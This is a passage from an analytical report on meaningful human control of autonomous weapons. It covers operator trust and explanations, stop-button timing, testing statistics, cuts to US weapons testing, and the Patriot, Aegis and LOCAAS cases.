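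Bhaskara concludes that showing the agent's reasoning generally helps, but that the value of adding more is unclear. Some of the disagreement about trust may arise because the questionnaires do not necessarily measure the same thing. All these experiments are about ten years old and mostly concerned routes and plans. None asked a participant to stop an attack within seconds.

Explanations could also raise trust without improving judgement, creating the false sense of security that worries Wood. The 87% and 89% in Mercado's experiment don't show whether this happened, because they cover only the missions in which the agent was right, and a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 100% on those.

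Suppose an operator receives eight recommendations, five right and three wrong. Without explanations, he accepts four of the right ones and rejects two of the wrong ones, so he makes six good decisions. With persuasive explanations, he accepts all five right ones but rejects only one wrong one, so he still makes six good decisions. His correct-use rate rises from 80% to 100%, but he now follows two bad recommendations instead of one. If the recommendations are for attacks, then under the same scores as before he gains 10 points for the extra target and loses 300 for the extra wrongful strike.

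Mercado and colleagues also counted how often people rejected bad recommendations, and overall performance improved as the display showed more information. Puscas cites other research in which telling people how uncertain a system was helped them take over from it. So explanations can improve judgement, but Puscas shares Wood's worry and warns that they can also reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works. One popular method, LIME, explains a decision by making small changes to the input and recording how the output changes, but its explanations are sometimes unreliable. An army choosing between displays should therefore test whether operators catch more of the weapon's mistakes, because a display that raises trust without helping them do so makes the weapon more dangerous.

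### When does a stop button give real control?

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an operator supervising an autonomous system must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a communication link or physical controls to do so.

The time he needs depends on how many attacks he has to deal with. Suppose a drone chooses a target 20 seconds before the last moment at which it can still turn away. An alert operator takes 4 seconds to notice that something is happening and 8 to judge the target, and the stop command takes 2 seconds to send and take effect. If he handles simultaneous attacks one after another, he needs

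time = notice + k × (judge + stop)

where k is the number of attacks he has to stop.

| Situation | Seconds needed (20 available) | Wrongful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, operator alert | 4 + 8 + 2 = 14 | 1 of 1 |
| One attack, operator slow to notice | 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 | 0 of 1 |
| One attack, slow link | 4 + 8 + 9 = 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Five attacks, judged one by one | 4 + 5 × (8 + 2) = 54 | 1 of 5 |
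| Five attacks, one button for all | 4 + 8 + 2 = 14 | 5 of 5, plus any proper attacks under way |

With five drones attacking at once, the operator can save only one target, even though he has a working button for each drone. A louder alarm would not help much, because even if he noticed the attacks at once, he would need 20 seconds to stop two, which is all the time he has. A display that let him judge each target in 4 seconds instead of 8 would let him stop two. To stop all five, he would have to judge each target in 1.2 seconds, which is too little time to tell a plumber's van from a gun truck, except perhaps when the picture is unusually clear.

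A single button that stops every drone solves this problem if stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe over a town, because the drones can circle and try again. But when a ship is under missile attack, stopping its guns may let a missile sink the ship, so the captain may be unwilling to press the stop button even if it works perfectly.

The commander can also make the button useful by setting a limit before launch. If the drones may start no more than one attack every 14 seconds, the operator has time to check each attack in turn. *Operationalising Human Control*, from the military website Grounded Curiosity, similarly argues that militaries may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. Slowing a swarm this way gives up some of the speed that makes it attractive.

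It also matters what happens when the operator runs out of time. If the drone needs his approval, it does not fire when he decides too late, but if he has only a veto, as Patriot crews did with about ten seconds to use it, it does. This difference remains even if the screens look almost identical and the operator is equally quick.

A stop button doesn't help, even when there is plenty of time to press it, if right and wrong targets look the same on the screen. An operator who sees only a red box labelled "gun truck" has no reason to stop the drone when the box surrounds a van.

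### Losing the link

If the enemy jams the link, the operator can't send the drone commands, so designers have to decide beforehand whether it will go home, circle and wait, or carry on. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a jammed link. A drone that reaches its limits of time or area without a link can only break off, since it can't receive more input from the operator. Until then, it may go on choosing targets.

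Drones that lose contact with their operator can be designed to return home or carry on, and neither is always safer. If they all return, the enemy can defeat the whole force with a jammer, but if they carry on, their orders may go out of date. A designer could let permission to attack expire after, say, ten minutes unless the operator renews it. This would limit the harm from an outdated order without letting jamming stop the attack immediately. The commander needs to know before launch which behavior the designer chose, since she can't change it afterwards.

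A stationary weapon may have people beside it who can shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that the 2012 directive required this for supervised defences that skipped senior review. The 2023 version dropped the requirement, so a network of missile launchers can now defend a base without anyone standing next to them. The crews are safer, but if the network fails, nobody may be close enough to switch a launcher off.

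### Keeping the operator ready

The 4 seconds in the timing example apply only if the operator is paying attention. Puscas thinks it is unreasonable to expect this for hours on end. An expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens until something suddenly does, and said that catching up is hard even with a good interface. Reliability makes the problem worse, because an operator who has watched hundreds of faultless attacks has little reason to expect the next one to go wrong. Researchers call this effect the automation conundrum.

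Designers can help keep an operator attentive by giving him something to do. Britain's defence ministry has suggested interfaces that ask operators to search for particular objects or look into anomalies, and others propose messages that prompt them to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, who developed the theory of situation awareness that Chen used, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. For example, an operator who is tracking civilian traffic near the target is already looking at the right street when a drone turns towards it. If he only has to press a key every minute to prove that he is awake, he may learn to do it without looking.

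Training has to cover what the weapon does badly, and people used to an older interface tend to carry their habits over to a new one. Puscas cites studies of self-driving cars that crashed because their drivers thought the car was more automated than it was at that moment. A drone operator could also mistake the mode, believing the drone would wait for his approval when someone had switched it to attack by itself. He would need to practise handling changes between the two modes, including unexpected ones. Software that keeps learning in the field makes this training harder. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, however many controls the crew has.

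### Must someone be able to stop every attack?

Work's CNAS paper proposes seven principles for using these weapons in combat:

1. A responsible human chain of command sets the objectives, rules and limits for every use.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for those decisions to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
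5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it within authorised limits without further oversight.
6. Continuous supervision is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and someone must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The sixth principle is the most controversial, because it rejects the idea that control always requires a stop button. Work's main example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He warns that a rule requiring such supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. Grounded Curiosity, however, argues that what people decide in earlier phases cannot replace control while the weapon is in use.

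Work's example is convincing for that bomb because someone has just chosen a particular group of vehicles, and there is little time for a bus to arrive before the munitions strike. His reasoning is weaker for a drone that searches for hours and may choose targets the commander has never seen. The commander's original decision might still cover a tank on an empty road. If the drone finds the tank beside a queue of refugees, it needs either a limit that makes it hold fire or an operator with enough time to stop it.

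## How much testing and use does it take to justify trust?

A commander who sends a drone beyond radio contact, over a road that refugees may be using, relies on it to hold fire when it should. Her main evidence that it will is how often it has flown and how often it has attacked something it shouldn't have. Even a record with no wrongful strikes doesn't show that it will never make one, because an unreliable weapon can avoid them for a while by chance.

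### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone has a probability q of making a wrongful strike on each mission, regardless of the results of the others. The chance of n missions in a row without a wrongful strike is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 3%, the chance of 100 clean missions is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians commonly consider luck a poor explanation at 5% or below, so after 100 clean missions they would say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%.

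Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the general rule. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − q is about −q when q is small, so nq ≈ 3. After n clean missions, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that a drone with a higher failure rate would complete n clean missions less than one time in 20, not that the drone has a 95% chance of being safe.

In the invented example, the autonomous drone was a better choice than the piloted one only if its wrongful-strike rate was below 0.77%. Showing that would take about 390 missions (3 ÷ 0.0077) without a wrongful strike. If one wrongful strike occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the drone needs about 620 missions in total.

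| Highest acceptable rate | Missions needed with no wrongful strikes | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the piloted drone's link is jammed) | 100 | 160 | 210 |
| 0.77% (the link works) | 390 | 620 | 820 |
| 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

How much testing is enough therefore depends on what else the commander could send. A hundred missions without errors would justify using the drone when the enemy has jammed the alternative, but not when the alternative works.

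A government might demand a wrongful strike rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for a weapon used among civilians. Showing this would take 30,000 flights without a wrongful strike, or more than four years at 20 flights a day. A single wrongful strike would add more than two years. If each test used up a $50,000 drone, the 30,000 flights would cost $1.5 billion. No army is likely to do this for each new model, so live testing alone is unlikely to show that a drone is that safe.

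A strict test also rejects good weapons. A drone with a true rate of 0.5% is good enough for the commander in the example, but it has only a 14% chance of flying 390 missions without a wrongful strike. Even a drone with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a third of the time. Testers will be tempted to keep flying until the numbers improve, which weakens the test, so they need to settle the rules before the first flight. For example, if they plan 390 missions but extend the series to 620 whenever there is a single failure, a drone at the 0.77% limit will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

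### Why a combat record proves less

The 3/n rule works only if past missions resemble the next one, if they are independent, and if someone would have noticed a wrongful strike. These conditions apply even to a drone that has flown 390 combat missions, which may seem better proven than one that has flown only on a range because tired crews have used it against real enemies.

Commanders tend to choose missions they think the drone can handle. Suppose 351 of the 390 missions were along open roads and 39 were in market streets. For the market streets, the rule gives 3/39, or about 7.7%, which is ten times the acceptable rate.

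Test ranges have the same problem. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists unrealistic range conditions, safety restrictions and differences between tested and fielded systems among the shortcomings found in a year of tests. Some testers do try to reproduce the difficulties of war. In a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, jammed attack drones' signals to see whether they could still find and hit targets (Military Times, *Jammed and confused*, 2025). Even 20 flights a day without a failure would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 3.75%.

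An enemy can also change the failure rate after testing ends. Suppose a particular arrangement of sheet metal always makes the drone attack the wrong vehicle, and it occurs by chance on one mission in 1,000. The drone would probably complete 390 missions without encountering it. If the enemy discovers the arrangement and sets it up on one mission in five, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 20%, even though the drone hasn't changed.

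Failures may also come in groups. Suppose an army makes 40 launches of ten drones each and sees no failures. If all 400 missions were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3/400, or 0.75%. But the ten drones in a launch share software, weather and targets. If they always succeed or fail together, the army has run only 40 trials, and the limit is about 3/40, or 7.5%. Real drones would fall somewhere between these two cases, so the army would have to estimate how often drones in the same launch fail together.

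Some wrongful strikes never enter the record, because nobody visits the site or the only pictures come from the drone that carried out the strike. If investigators detect a fraction d of wrongful strikes, a record with none reported shows only that q is below about 3/(dn). With 390 missions and a detection rate of 30%, that limit is 2.6%. The army would need 1,300 missions to bring it back to 0.77%. It also can't know d without investigating strikes that nobody complained about.

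Software updates add a further difficulty, because a mission record applies only to the version that flew the missions. If an army flies 100 missions a month and updates the software monthly, no version will fly more than 100 missions, so the limit never falls below 3%. Restarting the count after every small correction would be excessive, since most of the drone's behaviour may stay the same. But engineers have to show that it has, and with learned software a change meant to fix one mistake can introduce another.

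### What simulation and staged fielding add

A simulator can run 30,000 missions without endangering anyone. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on the drone's failure rate in the simulator, but that bound is useful only if the simulator resembles the war. If engineers build a simulated town without vans carrying pipes, the gun-truck drone will never attack one in the simulator. A simulated failure is more informative than a simulated success, because testers can try to reproduce the failure with a real drone, while a success may have happened only because the engineers left something out.

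DOT&E considers simulation necessary because no force can test a weapon live in every combat scenario, but it wants testers to keep comparing the models with physical results. In fiscal year 2025 it rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because neither provided enough resources to check the models properly.

Simulations can also show whether crews will cope. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Military Times, 2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated force of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against human-controlled opponents. The soldiers coordinated well, and the workload they reported stayed stable as missions became more complex. Using human opponents strengthened the test because people can look for tricks. But a study of this size can't reveal a fault that appears once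 in several hundred missions, and it didn't show that a real brigade could fight this way.

Staged fielding gathers evidence where the weapon will be used, before it can do much harm. At first the drone could fly without a warhead and record what it would have attacked. Then it could carry one but need the operator's approval for each attack. A bad proposal that he rejects counts as a failure without hurting anyone, so the army could collect most of its 390 results this way. Someone else should check the proposals afterwards, because automation bias may lead the operator to approve bad ones. If the results are good, the commander can let a few drones attack without approval in the kind of area where they were tested.

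DOT&E plans to use data from early operations in its assessments, which would suit a staged approach. But staging doesn't reduce the number of missions needed to justify trust, and an enemy may save its best deception until the army depends on the drone.

### What pilots went by

Few officers will calculate a confidence limit before a mission, but research on the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) gives some idea of what they might go by instead. The system takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It isn't a weapon, but pilots can switch it off, so it can save them only if they are willing to leave it on.

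Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, meaning it didn't pull up when they had the aircraft under control. Its reliability was the second most important reason. Engineers had designed it to prevent up to 98% of recorded crashes of this kind, and the pilots had seen it perform well in tests. They also valued two arrows on the display that showed when the system was about to act, and a pull-up manoeuvre like the one they had learned to fly.

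The engineers had ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing a collision below both. To learn when an automatic pull-up would be a nuisance, they asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their comfort and rate their anxiety. The system pulls up only after a pilot would normally have done so, but while the aircraft can still clear the ground. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute its success partly to how closely the engineers' culture matched that of the test pilots.

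Fifteen test pilots who knew the system well may not be typical. The Air Force also planned a four-year study of operational pilots, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In its first-year results, which Ho and colleagues published in 2017, pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, partly because it had saved lives. A known save is persuasive because the pilot would otherwise have died, but it is little evidence of how often the system fails.

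A commander of autonomous weapons would have less evidence to judge by than these pilots. A pilot notices every false alarm as it happens, while a drone's wrongful strike may happen miles from anyone who could recognise it. The drone's crew will, however, notice how often it interrupts them to request approval or refuses a target they think is good. A drone that seldom does either could win their trust for that reason, even if it makes too many wrongful strikes.

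Lyons and colleagues also warned that a pilot who expects the system to save him may fly more aggressively. Similarly, a commander who trusts a drone after many good missions might send it closer to civilians, where those missions are weaker evidence of how it will perform.

### After a visible error

A commander can use this arithmetic to judge how much one error should matter. After 390 clean missions, a wrongful strike raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.77% to about 1.2%. She should then prefer the piloted drone until the autonomous one has flown about 230 more clean missions, perhaps with an operator approving each attack. She should stop using the autonomous drone sooner, and for longer, if the strike reveals a cause that is common where she operates, such as pipes on vans.

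People often lose more trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes than its error rate justifies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. If commanders react the same way, one publicised error could lead them to abandon a drone that kills fewer civilians than the alternatives.

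In a follow-up published in 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. This is worrying for weapons, because a small amount of control could restore an operator's willingness to rely on a drone without making it any safer. For example, a stop button that works too slowly might still reassure the operator.

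Trust also seems to depend on how people explain an error. In the first-year Auto-GCAS results, some pilots attributed faults to hardware problems, which helped them keep trusting the system as a whole. That is reasonable if the hardware was at fault. But if a commander blames a broken sensor for a software error, she may replace the sensor and send the drone out again with the same flaw.

Trust also changes over longer periods. Wang and six co-authors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, made between 2021 and 2023, with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that measuring trust only once misses how it forms and fades as conditions change. But they studied normal flights, and the forecasting experiments put nobody's life at risk. We cannot tell from either how long commanders would avoid a weapon after it had killed the wrong people, or whether they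 would avoid it at all with an enemy approaching.

### The state of US operational testing

Most commanders will depend on other people's tests. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat conditions, after failures including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam (letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to the letter, its civilian posts fell from 126 to 30.

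GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more weapons, or kinds of weapon they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The office has since regained some posts. The report's breakdown by area adds up to 89 posts before the cuts, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The first figure is lower than the total in the report's letter, probably because the two count posts differently. The land warfare area recovered least, going from 19 posts to four and then five.

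The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some entries were merged, so not every missing programme lost its oversight. The larger gap for new weapons may be in a faster acquisition route that skips some of the usual steps. Only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the list as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and DOT&E staff feared that the armed services might use the route to avoid operational tests.

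Testing was often incomplete even for programmes on the list. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In 10 of its 28 system reports, it had too little data for a full assessment. It found four of the 11 systems it could assess (36%) operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a decline, and they were of many kinds, mostly not autonomous weapons. The share of adequate tests was similar to that in earlier years. The fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts began, so the figures don't include the full effect of the cuts.

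Forces may also receive a weapon before testing is finished. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the Army planned to field Dark Eagle, a non-autonomous missile, in 2026, though the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) didn't expect to have enough data to judge it until after March 2027.

The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons to reach troops even faster. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised not to declare systems ready "on paper", but didn't say when operational testing would begin.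 Involving frontline units could give future handlers the early familiarity that Wood recommends, and those units may find faults that a test range would miss.

The plan also has two weaknesses as a source of evidence. First, the National Law Review identifies one joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same organisation tests a weapon and has orders to deploy it quickly, it has a motive to interpret the results favourably. Second, the project's leaders want "a system built to adapt at scale". Frequent changes may keep a drone useful against an enemy who is also adapting, but each change leaves the commander with fewer relevant missions to judge it by.

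DOT&E sends its evaluations to the armed services, Congress and the defense secretary, so a brigade commander depends on her own service to pass on the findings. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the official reason, that enemies could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them. Critics in Congress and elsewhere object that the law requires public reports, and POGO, a watchdog group, found that the removed reports were still accessible by direct link in mid-August.

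Officers with a military access card can still read the reports, so the removal mainly affects journalists, researchers and others who might have noticed a problem. A fault that no tester has recorded is a more serious problem for the commander. If her drone was acquired through the faster route, there may be no independent report on it. She would then have to ask how many missions it has flown with its present software in places like hers, and who checked what it hit.

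## Have armed forces held back weapons they could not control?

US Army crews fired Patriot air-defence missiles at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was pleased with the result. It therefore had a combat record to judge Patriot by when it took the system to war in Iraq in 2003. In that war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. Commanders restricted the system after each shootdown, so Patriot is a good test of whether armed forces hold back weapons they can't control, though the evidence from it is mixed.

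### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other Army air defences, recounts Patriot's history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, it is therefore an operator-supervised weapon.

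Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer controlled most of it. That made sense in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the system did next.

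Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal operating mode. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that this mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, before the automatic mode had hurt anyone, the Army told units in its guidance not to use it.

The restriction lasted until 1991, when crews switched to automatic because Scuds arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, despite anecdotal reports of close calls, and Hawley thinks success made the Army complacent. The evidence for the Army's confidence in the mode came from one war and mainly one kind of target. Hawley warned about the mode in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002 its official guidance had made automatic engagement the default,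 according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### Two shootdowns and the order between them

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent it a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired at the aircraft.

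The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not on Iraq's, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew. The IFF might still have answered a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had also learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

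US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British account also says that the crew decided to launch, and CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado shootdown is therefore weak evidence of how an autonomous weapon behaves on its own. It is better evidence that human approval adds little when a person has a minute to judge a symbol on a screen that he has been trained to believe. CNA (2018) similarly argued, from other recent battlefields, that human control of the trigger pull alone will not adequately protect civilians.

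The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radar missile. An expert cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the pilot may have mistaken it for an Iraqi system. Other allied pilots knew when the radar tracking them was a Patriot's, and they distrusted the system but could not switch it off. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account of crews who released decoys, turned hard and made frantic calls to radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock.

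Those who did have that power compromised. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

About a week after the F-16 incident, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the system. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor, which had its own seeker, searched for the ballistic missile but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

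Because of the commanders' precaution, switching the launchers to ready was enough to fire a missile. Had the batteries been in semi-automatic mode with their launchers ready, the same order could not have fired a missile by itself, although crews would have had less time to stop a real incoming missile. An officer who restricts a weapon he distrusts can still fail to control it if he doesn't understand how the restriction interacts with the weapon's other settings.

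An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, which attributed the downing at least partly to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young men responsible.

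The second restriction was much tighter. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the coalition never learned what harm the order might have done. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

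### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine of the enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of accidents involving military software, gives three mistakes in 12 engagements, apparently because it includes the F-16 that fired first.

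Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the board examined. If Patriot shot down aircraft on two of these, it spared the other 99.995%. A crew could serve for the whole war, see friendly aircraft pass safely every day and conclude that Patriot made no mistakes. Yet 18% of its engagements (2 of 11) were against friendly aircraft, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The design suited a heavy missile attack but was badly matched to these conditions. With 900 enemy missiles and the same error rate, only about 0.2% of engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

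The board named three shortfalls: IFF performed very poorly, the various air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's procedures, displays and software did not suit the conditions. The IFF problems had shown up in many training exercises, and the board "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix them. The armed forces took Patriot to Iraq despite knowing about these problems before the war.

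*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors fixed the requirements early and heard from users late, when changes were expensive, so crews had to work around the remaining flaws. On this account, a commander in 2003 had to choose between a flawed Patriot and no missile defence for the troops, because a better Patriot would have required decisions that other people had failed to make years before. Refusing to use it would have been hard to justify while Iraq was firing missiles.

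The inquiries also disagree about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can provide it reliably, because attention fades over a long, quiet watch. The Army changed its procedures and now teaches crews to question how the system has classified an aircraft, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He does not want to abandon automation, because he thinks operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He wants crews to train on hard cases so that they learn when they can trust the system and when they need to check it.

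### Aegis and the Navy's preference for people

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships and has a comparable range of modes. CSET compares the two systems to find out how much an organisation's habits affect reliance on similar machines.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most automated setting** | Fires at threats that meet set parameters unless a person stops it | The same |
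| **Official preference** | Automatic engagement as the default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by the crew |
| **Identifying a contact** | Crews trained to act fast and trust the system | Several sailors take part, and can do the work by hand even in an automated mode |
| **Known shootdowns by mistake** | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An airliner in 1988 and a friendly aircraft in 2024 |

CSET concludes that the Army built a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people. The contrast is plausible, though some of the evidence for it is thin. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may well be working badly, but the same passage tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. A sailor who followed that rule would have been as dangerous to a Tornado with a broken IFF as a soldier who trusted his Patriot.

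The manual also appeared three years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, so it cannot show how the Navy trained crews before then. CSET uses the case to show that a preference for human decisions can fail too. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

*Machine Failing* puts less of the blame on the crew. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator of altitude change, to the point of shouting at his boss. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone. By the time the crew asked about the old number, Aegis had apparently reassigned it to an American aircraft that was descending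 to land on a carrier. If so, a sailor who distrusted Aegis and double-checked the altitude could have got the wrong answer.

A more recent case is closer to the Patriot shootdowns. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that people in the ship's combat centre mistook the jets, which their screens showed as "unknown", for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces from Yemen had just attacked the group.

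The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The U.S. Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes weeks of earlier faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share what they see. The strike group left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

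In both 2003 and 2024, people knew that IFF was unreliable, but units under missile attack kept relying on it. Navy practice left the final decision to a captain, and he got it wrong. Two errors with Aegis and two with Patriot over several decades are too few to tell which service has the safer approach, but they count against the idea that an officer who knows about a fault will hold fire until someone fixes it.

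### Weapons that never entered service or never fired

Armed forces can also hold a weapon back by never fielding it. The best example is LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly about 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or lasted longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but also raised the price and introduced new vulnerabilities.

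The size of the search area mattered so much because a larger area is more likely to contain civilian lorries that LOCAAS would confuse with launchers. Suppose such lorries are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square miles (an invented figure). The chance that a 62-square-mile search area contains at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁶², or about 46%. In an area half that size, it is about 27%. The weapon's software is the same in both cases, so its good test results could not settle the question.

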